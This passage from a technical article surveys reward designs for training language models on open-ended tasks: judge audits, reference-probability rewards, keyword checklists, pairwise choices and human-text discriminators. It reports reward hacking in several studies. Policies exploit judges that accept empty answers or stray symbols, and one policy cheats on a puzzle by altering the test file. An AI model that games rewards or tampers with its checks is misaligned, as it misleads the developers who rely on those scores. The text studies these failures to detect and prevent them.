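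(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q) / 7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If an empty answer is the only accepted response in its group of eight, q is 1/8 and the empty answer's advantage is about 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct responses, q is 6/8 and that advantage falls to 0.54.

Rejected responses matter too, because their advantage is −√(7q / (8(1 − q))). Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 21% of its responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. Take an empty answer that such a judge accepts 60% of the time. Treating those acceptance rates as the group averages, its expected advantage is

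- on hard problems, 0.6 × 1.81 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.90
- on easy problems, 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 1.25 = −0.08

Training makes an empty answer more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response. With the same false-positive rate, the empty answer would therefore become more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

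The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. The researchers did not test whether the contrast would disappear if they trained with a different advantage formula. They calculate that Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would still give an accepted answer about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

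### How much depends on the planting

None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which flaw a policy exploits when it already writes empty answers at a noticeable rate, but gives little evidence of how it would start writing them. Policies evidently can start on their own, since the policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 7B model that trained for longer, discovered symbols and gibberish without any planting.

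The 12 exploited runs also started from only three versions of one 1.5B policy, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 unrelated runs would. A larger model might find tricks outside the 14 kinds, and an audit that looks only for known kinds would miss them.

Judges also vary widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly everything in the audit except a stray symbol, which it accepted on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model in the same series, accepted no type of empty answer on more than 1.5% of problems. xVerify, a small model trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, did better still, and no policy exploited it.

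### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to this danger. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and deliberately corrupted the test results. When each group had a 20% chance of having all its results reversed, the trained model scored within about one point of a model trained on clean results, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points.

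Reversing a group's results reverses its advantages. With 20% of groups reversed, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of the usual strength. The researchers drew new errors each time, so no style of response could reliably trigger them. They note that their experiment doesn't model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied persistent errors in a tiny model that multiplies single digits. The verifier accepted the correct product and some planted wrong answers. It accepted one wrong answer on every problem and others on only one problem each. Two repairs removed the same number of errors. The trained model reached 98.7% accuracy after the repair that removed the answer accepted everywhere, and 90.9% after the one that removed the scattered answers. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38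 points.

The difference arises largely because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give that answer on others, and if the verifier accepts it there too, the effect builds up. A model with about 100,000 parameters is far smaller than a chatbot, but an empty answer can also be reused across problems. It contains nothing specific to the question, so a judge that accepts it once may accept it almost anywhere.

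### Auditing a judge of essays

Part of such an audit also works for essays. A developer can give the judge a blank page, a stray symbol and a lone opening sentence, and see whether any of them scores well. These are plainly not essays, so the developer doesn't need a hidden program to check the judge's scores. If the judge scores them low and the policy almost never writes them, the policy is unlikely to collapse into empty text at the start of training.

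The judge may still overrate some real essays, such as those that end by praising their own thoroughness. In the mathematics experiments, a program could show that an accepted answer was wrong, so researchers could calculate a false-positive rate. No program can determine how many marks such an essay would deserve without its last paragraph, so the second factor in exposure has no agreed value. The first factor may be much larger than in mathematics, because models already write long introductions and confident conclusions without anyone planting them.

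Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make up for the missing checker by adding a known error to a judge's score. The error is a fixed bonus for any response with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They can then subtract the bonus and see whether the rest of the score is still rising. Across two sets of tasks and four features, the policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two the policy wrote the feature too rarely to discover the bonus, which would fit the idea of exposure.

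With an ordinary judge, the developer doesn't know which features earn undeserved marks or how many marks they earn, so she has to rely on a gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this for responses scored by checklist, but cautions that such a judge "is not ground truth".

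## Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward

Some researchers avoid a judge's errors by training without a judge. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, including the reference answer. After the policy reasons about a question, a program can therefore compute the probability that the policy writes the reference answer next, and use that probability as the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* calls its version VeriFree and derives it from the ordinary 0-or-1 reward.

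### From sampled answers to a probability

In ordinary RLVR, the policy gets a question x, writes some reasoning z and then an answer y, and a verifier compares y with the reference answer y*. Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct, so the reward is 1 if y is identical to y* and 0 otherwise. Now hold the question and the reasoning fixed, and consider every answer the policy could write next. The expected reward is the sum, over all these answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

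expected reward = Σ P(y | x, z) × (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0)

Every term is zero except the one for y*, which leaves

expected reward = P(y* | x, z)

VeriFree uses this probability directly. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then adds the reference answer in place of the policy's own. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the reference answer, and the reward is the product of these probabilities.

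This removes some luck from training. Suppose half of the policy's attempts at reasoning give the reference answer a probability of 0.9, and the other half give it 0.1. The average reward is 0.5 with either method. If the policy samples an answer each time, the rewards are zeros and ones, with a variance of 0.25. If the probabilities themselves are the rewards, the variance is 0.16. The other 0.09 came from good reasoning that happened to end in a wrong answer and bad reasoning that ended in the right one. The paper proves that, under the one-string assumption, VeriFree's updates to the policy are the same on average as those from sampled answers, and their variance is never higher.

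Each update has two parts. Reasoning that gives the reference answer an above-average probability becomes more likely, and the policy also learns to write the reference answer after that reasoning. VeriFree weights the second part by the reward. In the paper's example, the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left when the correct answer is 6. Two earlier methods, which use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, would train the policy at full weight to write "6" after this reasoning, which could teach it to disregard its own conclusions. VeriFree gives the second part little weight here because "6" is an unlikely continuation.

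### When several wordings are right

The derivation fails when more than one string is correct. Suppose the reasoning reaches the right value, and the policy then writes "8/5" 60% of the time and "1.6" 40% of the time. A verifier that recognises both would give a reward of 1 every time. VeriFree gives 0.6 if the stored answer is "8/5" and 0.4 if it is "1.6". Gupta and Joshi describe this as replacing the false positives of a model-based verifier with the false negatives of exact matching.

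The loss is larger when the answer is a phrase. In the wheat question, a policy might get the biology right but divide its probability among dozens of phrasings, so that "Production of ATP and [H]" gets only 1%. Reasoning that uses the reference phrase would then get a higher reward than equally good reasoning that uses the words "the cells make ATP".

The VeriFree researchers limited the problem by training only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000. When they gave the method several equivalent answers per question, accuracy improved slightly. That experiment used mathematics problems, where equivalent answers are often the same value in different notation, so the result is weak evidence about prose.

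### Averaging over the tokens

A single unlikely token can greatly reduce the product of the token probabilities, but it affects their mean much less. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.072 and the mean is 0.6. If the last probability drops to 0.01, the product falls to 0.0072, but the mean falls only to 0.57.

*RLPR* uses the mean for this reason, and it doesn't need VeriFree's limit on length. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

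The mean has its own weaknesses. It isn't the probability of any event, so VeriFree's derivation no longer applies. It also weights every token equally, so the word "not" can change the mean of a ten-token answer by at most 0.1, even though it may decide the answer's meaning. And the model predicts each token of the reference answer with the earlier ones in its context, so after "Production of ATP and" it may well assign "[H]" a high probability however poor the reasoning was.

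RLPR partly corrects for answers that were already likely. It computes the same mean without any reasoning, subtracts this base score, and sets negative results to zero:

reward = max(0, mean with reasoning − mean without reasoning)

If the base score is 0.55, the reasoning in the example gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. Reasoning that lowers the mean to 0.40 gets zero. All rollouts for a prompt have the same base score, so subtracting it doesn't change their advantages under GRPO, and only the cut-off at zero can affect them. Even so, removing the correction lowered accuracy on TheoremQA by 2.7 points. RLPR also skips prompts whose rollouts all get similar rewards, and removing this filter lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

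### Scoring the answer that the policy wrote

VeriFree and RLPR score only the reasoning, so the policy can't earn reward by replacing its answer with a stray symbol that a judge would wrongly accept. But RLPR's updates still cover the whole response, including the answer. If good reasoning ends in a wrong answer, training makes both more likely.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer instead. Their reward (CER) is the probability of the reference answer given that the policy has written this particular answer. They estimate it from the reasoning in all the rollouts for the question, usually 16. For each piece of reasoning s, they compute the probability of the written answer a and that of the reference answer a*. The reward is the average probability of the reference answer, weighted by the probability of the written one:

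reward = Σ P(a | s) × P(a* | s) / Σ P(a | s)

An answer therefore scores well if the reasoning that tends to produce it also tends to produce the reference answer. One question in their data is "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose, with invented numbers, that three pieces of reasoning lead to these probabilities:

| Answer | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Reasoning 3 |
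|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The reward for "It is not deterministic" is (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.05) / 0.42, or about 0.48. "No" gets about 0.50, and "Yes" gets 0.085. Exact matching would have given the paraphrase a reward of 0. In the actual training run, the policy's 16 answers to this question had 10 wordings, and all of them earned some reward.

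Wrong answers can also earn some reward. Another question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, got a reward of 0.752, while 13 got 0.313 and 94 got almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. It gives 13 credit because the policy could reach either number from similar reasoning. A mistake will therefore earn reward when the policy is split between it and the correct answer.

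Xiao and colleagues prove that CER, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the probability of an exact match. CER still trains the policy differently from an exact-match reward, because each update treats the rewards as fixed numbers. A paraphrase of the reference answer with an above-average CER becomes more likely, whereas an exact-match reward would make it less likely.

### A bonus for other wordings

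Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus to RLPR's kind of reward to stop the policy from settling on the reference answer's wording. They compute the mean token probability of the reference answer, and also that of the answer the policy wrote after the same reasoning. If the policy's answer is slightly less likely than the reference answer, it earns the bonus. With their default settings,

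reward = 0.99 × reference mean + 0.01 × gap

where the gap is the reference mean minus the mean of the policy's own answer. The second term applies only if the gap is positive and no more than a tenth of the reference mean.

Suppose the reference mean is 0.80 and the policy's answer has a mean of 0.75. The gap of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.08, so the reward is 0.792 plus a bonus of 0.0005. The bonus is at most a thousandth of the reference mean. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could magnify it, but only in groups whose rewards are otherwise nearly equal. The formula doesn't compare meanings, so a wrong answer with a suitable gap also earns the bonus.

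Huang and colleagues nevertheless report more varied output. They had another model reword the reference answers, and checked by hand that a sample of 2,000 rewordings kept the meaning. The policy trained with DARL gave these rewordings a higher probability than the one trained with RLPR did.

### Results on short answers

All four methods were trained on questions from WebInstruct, a collection prepared by General-Reasoner's developers, and tested on benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row uses a different model or set of benchmarks, so figures can be compared only within a row. The separate verifier is the small model from General-Reasoner.

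| Experiment | Untrained | Rule | Separate verifier | VeriFree | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree paper, Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | – | 63.0 | 63.5 | – |
| VeriFree paper, Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | – | 65.9 | 67.2 | – |
| RLPR paper, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 (RLPR) |
| CER paper, Qwen3-4B, six benchmarks | 30.8 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 (CER) |
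| CER paper, Qwen3-8B, six benchmarks | 38.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 52.3 (CER) |
| DARL paper, Qwen2.5-7B, six benchmarks | 37.7 | 48.8 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 51.3 (DARL) |

VeriFree slightly beat the separate verifier in its own paper but trailed it by about three points in the other papers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, the same 4B starting model reached 63.5% with VeriFree in the original paper and 58.7% in Xiao and colleagues' replication. The training questions and sampling settings differed, and only the original paper was limited to very short answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that a method's scores can also vary with the model that grades the test, but this matters less for multiple-choice questions.

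The replication by Xiao and colleagues also only partly fits the argument from variance, which is that VeriFree should do better than exact matching because it has the same expected reward and lower variance. VeriFree did better when they trained on mathematics, by 5.0 points with the 4B model and 3.8 with the 8B model, but exact matching did better when they trained on general questions, by 1.6 and 1.1 points.

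CER beats the separate verifier by a point or less, and dropping the verifier didn't save time when CER used all 16 pieces of reasoning. Training the 4B model then took 67.4 hours, compared with 57.5 with the verifier. With four pieces, CER took 55.6 hours and scored 48.0%, still slightly above the verifier's 47.7%. On mathematics training data, CER and the rule scored almost the same.

RLPR's lead over the rule was also about a point with Qwen, but nearly four points with a Llama model from Meta (42.3% against 38.5%). *RLPR* also compares the rewards with the judgments of human annotators, who marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions as correct or incorrect. The probability reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the separate verifier and 61% for the rule. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the responses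 didn't come from a policy being trained on this reward.

DARL averaged 1.3 points more than RLPR on the six benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, where DARL scored 23.3% and RLPR 16.3%. The average gain on the other five was 0.2 points.

### Long answers

None of these four methods was used to train a model on essays or stories. Huang and colleagues came closest by testing their models on WritingBench, where a 7B critic model scores pieces of writing. DARL scored 70.9, RLPR 67.5 and VeriFree 69.5, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 80.7. The models could evidently still write after training on short answers, but we can't tell from these scores whether the probability of a reference essay would be a useful reward.

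The difference was much larger with Llama, where DARL scored 71.6 and RLPR scored 53.5. The table lists 66.3 for the untrained Llama model, which would mean RLPR made its writing worse. However, five of the untrained model's seven scores are identical to those of General-Reasoner, a different model, so the 66.3 may be a copying error.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on long answers. These were responses to everyday instructions, from the Alpaca dataset, and mathematical proofs, from NuminaMath. Models trained with VeriFree learned almost nothing from either dataset, because its reward is the probability of reproducing the reference answer exactly, which is close to zero for a long text.

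Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The product of these probabilities is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Better reasoning that raises each probability to 0.55 multiplies the product by more than a hundred million, but the result is still only about 10⁻⁵². The researchers' training algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so such a small difference has no practical effect. The logarithms of the two products are about −139 and −120, which are far enough apart for training to use.

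Rewarding the logarithm of the reference answer's probability was the only variant that worked on both short and long answers. On long answers, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write the reference answer without reasoning first. The model's reasoning on these answers shrank early in training and stayed very short, whereas on mathematics problems it grew back. Rewarding longer reasoning, or penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. One plausible cause is that the opening of a long reference answer already helps the model predict the rest, so reasoning beforehand adds little.

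Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured success on these texts by the probability the trained model assigned to the reference answer. A model can do well on this measure by closely imitating the reference texts, whether or not readers would prefer what it writes.

More recently, *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) went back to short answers. It also rewards the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, and it adjusts the advantage of each reasoning token according to how well the token fits that answer. Training with the logarithmic reward alone gave an average exact-match accuracy of 36.4% on four general benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for a 0-or-1 reward and 37.0% for the full method.

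### A reward that moves with the policy

The reference answer still comes from outside the policy, but the reward now depends on the probability the policy assigns to it. Each update changes that probability, so the same reasoning can receive a reward of 0.3 early in training and 0.6 later. Recomputing a reward requires a copy of the policy from the exact training step when the reward was computed, and for CER it also requires the other reasoning sampled for the question.

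Even then, she has little to contest. She could refute a judge's mistaken verdict by pointing to the reference answer. But if the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.2 after flawless reasoning, she can't show that the number is wrong, because it accurately states how likely the policy is to produce that answer, even though it doesn't measure whether the reasoning was right.

The reward can therefore rise because the policy reasons better, or because it has memorised stored answers or picked up their style. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* found that the average probability of the reference answer rose together with accuracy on MMLU-Pro in an 8B training run, with a correlation of 0.82. Only a test on other questions can distinguish better reasoning from memorisation or imitation of style.

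VeriFree also has almost nothing to reinforce if the policy gives the correct answer a negligible probability after every line of reasoning it generates. A separate verifier would not help much either, because the policy would hardly ever produce a correct answer to reward. But a policy that can write a good letter of condolence may still give the reference letter a negligible probability. Using the logarithm of that probability as the reward would restore a training signal, but it would teach the policy to write that particular letter, unless developers first turn the letter into separate checks that other good letters can also pass.

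## Essays and instructions scored against one written example

Good condolence letters differ in wording, but most express sympathy, and many recall the dead person or offer help. RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards) rewards a response for covering points like these. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each reference text into keywords and small style checks before training starts. A program applies both during training, so no judge scores the policy's responses.

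### From a reference text to a set of checks

GPT-4o-mini prepares the checks for each prompt in four steps:

1. It writes three reference answers.
2. Looking only at the prompt, it lists the key points that an answer must cover.
3. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from each reference answer. They make up about 15% of the text.
4. It reads a reference answer and writes three to six short Python functions. Each returns true or false for a feature such as length, number of paragraphs or use of bullet points, and has a weight. The weights add up to 1.

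Suppose the prompt asks for a short letter to a colleague whose father has died, and there is only one reference:

> Dear Maya, I was very sorry to hear of your father's death. I remember how he made everyone laugh at the summer party. Please take all the time you need. I can cover your meetings. With sympathy, Tom

GPT-4o-mini might produce these key points and keywords:

| Key point | Keywords, in the order of the reference |
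|---|---|
| Express sympathy | sorry, father's death, sympathy |
| Share a memory of him | laugh, summer party |
| Offer practical help | time, cover, meetings |

The style checks might require 25 to 60 words (weight 0.5), no headings or bullet points (0.3) and an opening "Dear" (0.2).

For each key point, the program lists the keywords that appear in the rollout, in order and with repeats. It then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts, ignoring any others in between. The score for the key point is

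length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The content reward is the average score over the key points. If there are several references, the program uses the best score for each key point. The style reward is the total weight of the checks that the rollout passes. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Now suppose the policy writes:

> Dear Maya, I am so sorry about your father. He made us all laugh at the summer party. Take whatever time you need, and I will cover your meetings. Tom

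This letter has one of the three sympathy keywords and all the keywords in the other two groups, so its scores are 1/3, 1 and 1, and its content reward is 0.78. It passes every style check, which brings the final reward to 0.89.

Dividing by the longer list discourages repetition. If the letter mentioned "laugh" and "summer party" twice each, its list for that key point would have four entries and only two would match, so the score would drop from 1 to 0.5.

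Jiang and colleagues also run the checks on the reference itself, and discard a prompt if the reference's content and style rewards are both below 0.7. As worded, this rule can keep style checks that the reference fails, because a reference nearly always gets a high content score when compared with itself.

### A good letter marked down and a cruel one passed

Here is a letter that many people would rather receive than the reference:

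> Dear Maya, When I started here, your dad phoned the office looking for you and ended up talking me through my first week. I still use his advice about Mondays. There is soup on your doorstep. Don't write back. Tom

It contains none of the keywords, so its content reward is 0. It passes the style checks and gets 0.5 overall. The next letter gets a perfect 1:

> Dear Maya, I am sorry, but your father's death earns you no sympathy here. Nobody will laugh at the summer party if you mope. There is no time for grief, and I won't cover your meetings. Tom

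Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their style checks cover only measurable features, but write that the content reward implicitly captures aspects such as tone. The cruel letter shows that the content reward can miss tone, since every keyword can appear in a sentence that means the opposite.

A polite policy will rarely write the cruel letter, so training is unlikely to reinforce it. The good letter's low score is a more practical problem. If a group contains that letter and three conventional ones with rewards of 0.89, GRPO gives each conventional letter an advantage of 0.5 and the good one −1.5, so training would make the best of the four letters less likely.

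Jiang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a reference is too narrow a target. Keywords leave most of the wording free, a rollout can match whichever of the three references fits it best, and using one reference instead of three lowered their average benchmark score only slightly, from 31.1 to 30.7.

They also tested variety by sampling five responses per prompt and measuring Self-BLEU, which is higher when responses share more word sequences. The RLVRR policy scored 24.0, a policy trained with a reward model 23.9, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model 23.7. By this measure, RLVRR's responses were about as varied as those produced by the usual methods.

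But Self-BLEU compares the policy's responses with each other. Five letters could all express sympathy, share a memory and offer help in different words, without including any other kind of good letter. The small loss from using one reference instead of three is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all three references and they may have been similar. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to collect several excellent answers to the same prompt from different people and see how many the checks reward.

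### What training on the checks achieved

The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts with GRPO and tested the policies on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions. GPT-4.1-mini judged three and part of a fourth, and a program scored the fifth. The table shows the average over all five. One benchmark barely affects this average because it uses a scale of 1 to 10 while the others use percentages.

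| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU (word sequences shared with the reference) | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini marking a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
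| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR has the best average in every column, 2.0 to 2.5 points above the reward model. Jiang and colleagues claim that it "substantially outperforms" imitation with ten times as much data, but the difference is only 0.6 to 1.5 points. The figures are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't show how much the runs varied.

RLVRR's lead over the reward model also depends on which model writes the references. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer of the references and checks, RLVRR's score with the 3B model fell to 28.9, practically the same as the reward model's 28.8. GPT-4o-mini may write better references, or the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may give higher scores to text that resembles the writing of another OpenAI model. The results can't separate these explanations because GPT-4.1-mini was the only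 judge.

Much of the improvement over the untrained 3B model came without a reward for writing. Training it only on mathematics problems, with a rule as the verifier, raised its open-ended average from 9.6 to 22.6. The model had not learned to follow instructions, and practice at answering questions of any kind probably helped. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended prompts raised the average to 30.7, close to the score from RLVRR alone, and matched the mathematics results of training on 10,000 mathematics problems. Developers can therefore combine the two kinds of reward in one run without much loss on either kind of task.

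To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time, again with the 3B model:

| Version of the reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| Keywords taken directly from the reference, without key points | 30.2 |
| Style checks without weights | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Random 15% of the reference's words as keywords | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
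| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition | 17.8 |

Choosing keywords at random, after removing very common words such as "the", still gave 27.0. So most of the content reward's benefit comes from reproducing some of the reference's words in order, and choosing the important words adds about four points. Rewarding only the presence of keywords did no better than dropping the content reward, because the policy wrote extremely long answers to include as many keywords as possible.

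Preparing the checks cost about $21 in GPT-4o-mini fees. Training steps took 0.7% longer with the checks than with random rewards, compared with 8.3% longer with the reward model. Anyone with the keywords and Python functions can recompute a reward exactly. But if Maya's friend complains that his letter deserved more than 0.5, the program can only confirm that the letter lacks the keywords.

### Choosing between two stored responses

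Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, give the policy a question with a definite answer instead. They show it a writing prompt and, in random order, two existing responses, one that the training data marks as preferred and one it marks as rejected. The policy reasons about which is better and answers A or B. A program returns 1 if the letter belongs to the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

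In this exercise, the policy learns to recognise better writing instead of writing a response to the prompt. The researchers hope this will help it write better.

Guessing between two responses is right half the time, which weakens the training signal. Suppose half of the policy's rollouts compare the responses carefully and choose the preferred one 80% of the time, while the other half guess. The average reward is 0.65. In a large group, the average advantage of a careful rollout is (0.80 − 0.65) / 0.48, or about 0.31, and that of a guess is −0.31. On a mathematics problem where guessing never worked, the average advantages would be about 0.82 and −0.82. Training on the pairwise comparison still favours careful rollouts, but less strongly, and rewards for lucky guesses add noise.

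Randomizing the order of the responses prevents the policy from earning reward by always answering A, but it doesn't prevent other shortcuts. If the preferred responses are usually longer, a policy can score well by choosing the longer one without judging the writing.

The program also doesn't check the reasoning. In an example from an appendix to the revised paper, the policy compares two recipes for herb tea. It can hardly decide between them, then argues that the first is better because it doesn't suggest adding honey, but its final answer is B, the second recipe. If B is the stored preference, this rollout gets the full reward.

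### Who preferred the preferred responses

The pairs come from three public collections: Magpie Pro, RM_OA_HH and the Multifaceted Collection. Zhang and colleagues once call their examples "human-annotated" but don't explain who labelled them. That description is doubtful for at least some of the data, because Jiang and colleagues list Magpie as a synthetic corpus, meaning language models generated its text. The initials in RM_OA_HH suggest OpenAssistant and Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, for which people made the comparisons. So the labels are probably a mix of human and machine preferences.

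The labels are the only standard in this exercise. The program can verify that the policy chose B and that the collection lists B as preferred, but not that B is better. If the label came from a reward model biased toward long answers, the policy will be trained to have the same bias.

### How much the choices helped

The original experiments didn't use the multiple-choice questions alone. Zhang and colleagues mixed them in equal proportion with ordinary prompts, on which the policy wrote responses and a reward model scored them. They compared this mixture with two policies trained entirely with the reward model, one on the ordinary prompts and another that also answered the prompts from the pairs. All started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These are the averages over eight benchmarks:

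| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 32.70 |
| Reward model, ordinary prompts | 36.28 |
| Reward model, ordinary prompts and prompts from the pairs | 34.86 |
| Reward model on ordinary prompts, choices between pairs | 38.69 |

The headline gain in this version is 5.99 points over the untrained model. The gain over the better of the two policies trained with the reward model was 2.41 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. The score on that benchmark rose from 28.78 to 39.41. The responses were about as long as the baseline's, so length probably doesn't explain the difference.

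The revised version is retitled *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* and emphasizes a more demanding comparison. It reports a gain of 3.29 points over reinforcement learning with a reward model on seven benchmarks. Gains were smaller with other starting models.

The revised method also includes a small reward from a reward model, because the policy's responses had become too short. The multiple-choice reward can't correct this, since it doesn't depend on the responses the policy writes itself. The method therefore still relies partly on a reward model's scores, even though a program checks the choices.

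### Many human examples instead of one target

A third approach compares the policy's writing with thousands of human examples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person rather than the policy wrote a given text. The policy's reward is

reward = result of the verifier (1 or 0) × discriminator's probability

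A rollout that fails the verifier receives no reward, however human it seems. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest rollouts, so it can learn to recognise new patterns as they develop.

Suppose a feature occurs in a share h of human texts and a share p of the policy's texts. An ideal discriminator that saw equal numbers of both, and only this feature, would give a text with the feature a probability of

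h / (h + p)

In one experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, while more than half of the stories from a policy trained without the discriminator did. With shares of 10% and 50%, an ominous story would score 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, and any other story 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64. Training would make ominous stories rarer until they reached 10%, when both scores would be 0.5. A comparison with one reference can't make this correction, because the fault is only in how often the policy writes ominous stories, which can't be seen in a single story.

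Damani and colleagues first tested the method, VARL, on tasks where a program can verify the output. In one, the policy fixes bugs in Python programs, and the demonstrations are 22,000 fixes by human programmers. Rewarding only passed tests led the policy to rewrite whole programs, against the instructions in its prompt. With VARL, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, nearly as much as with the tests alone, and the policy's edits stayed about as small as the programmers'.

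Another task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy could cheat by altering the file that tests its answer. When the policy was first trained to imitate demonstrations and then rewarded for passing tests, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time. The demonstrations came from an OpenAI model and a tenth of them also cheated, so they didn't have to be perfect. But most had to be honest, because a discriminator can recognise cheating only if it is rarer in the demonstrations than in the policy's answers.

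The open-ended text data consisted of 25,000 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, selected for high reader scores. The "verifiable" reward is an LLM judge's choice, and no program checks the story. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compares the policy's story with the human story for the same prompt, and the policy's story passes if the judge prefers it.

Gemini first summarises each story under headings such as plot, characters and style, and the discriminator takes only this summary as input. When the researchers gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which also learns a reward that recognises expert writing, adds checks in code to deal with surface features instead.

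GPT-5.5 judged the final stories using a different prompt. VARL raised the share of stories that beat the human one from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's choice alone did slightly better on this measure, but about 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. Its stories were also the least varied on 15 features that GPT-5.5 labelled, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. Imitating the human stories lowered the win rate, because the policy's stories lost coherence and fell into loops.

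VARL's stories therefore resembled human ones more closely, with little loss in judged quality, but they still lost to the Reddit story almost four times out of five. Training a policy with the discriminator but no judge improved its win rate only marginally, so resembling human writing wasn't enough to make the stories good.

The policy no longer has to match a particular story, but the demonstrations still limit it to the kinds of story that Reddit users wrote and liked, as far as Gemini's summaries can describe them. If the policy wrote an excellent story of a kind absent from the 25,000, h would be zero, and an ideal discriminator would give the story no reward even if the judge preferred it.

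## Medical advice scored by a checklist

Doctors may agree on points that every good reply to a worried patient should contain, such as when to go to hospital. A rubric can list these points as criteria, and a judge can score replies against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions.

### HealthBench

They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own physician-written rubric. Most criteria earn points, but some deduct them, for example when a response contains false information. A judge model marks the criteria, and the score for a conversation is

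score = points for all criteria met, including deductions / total positive points

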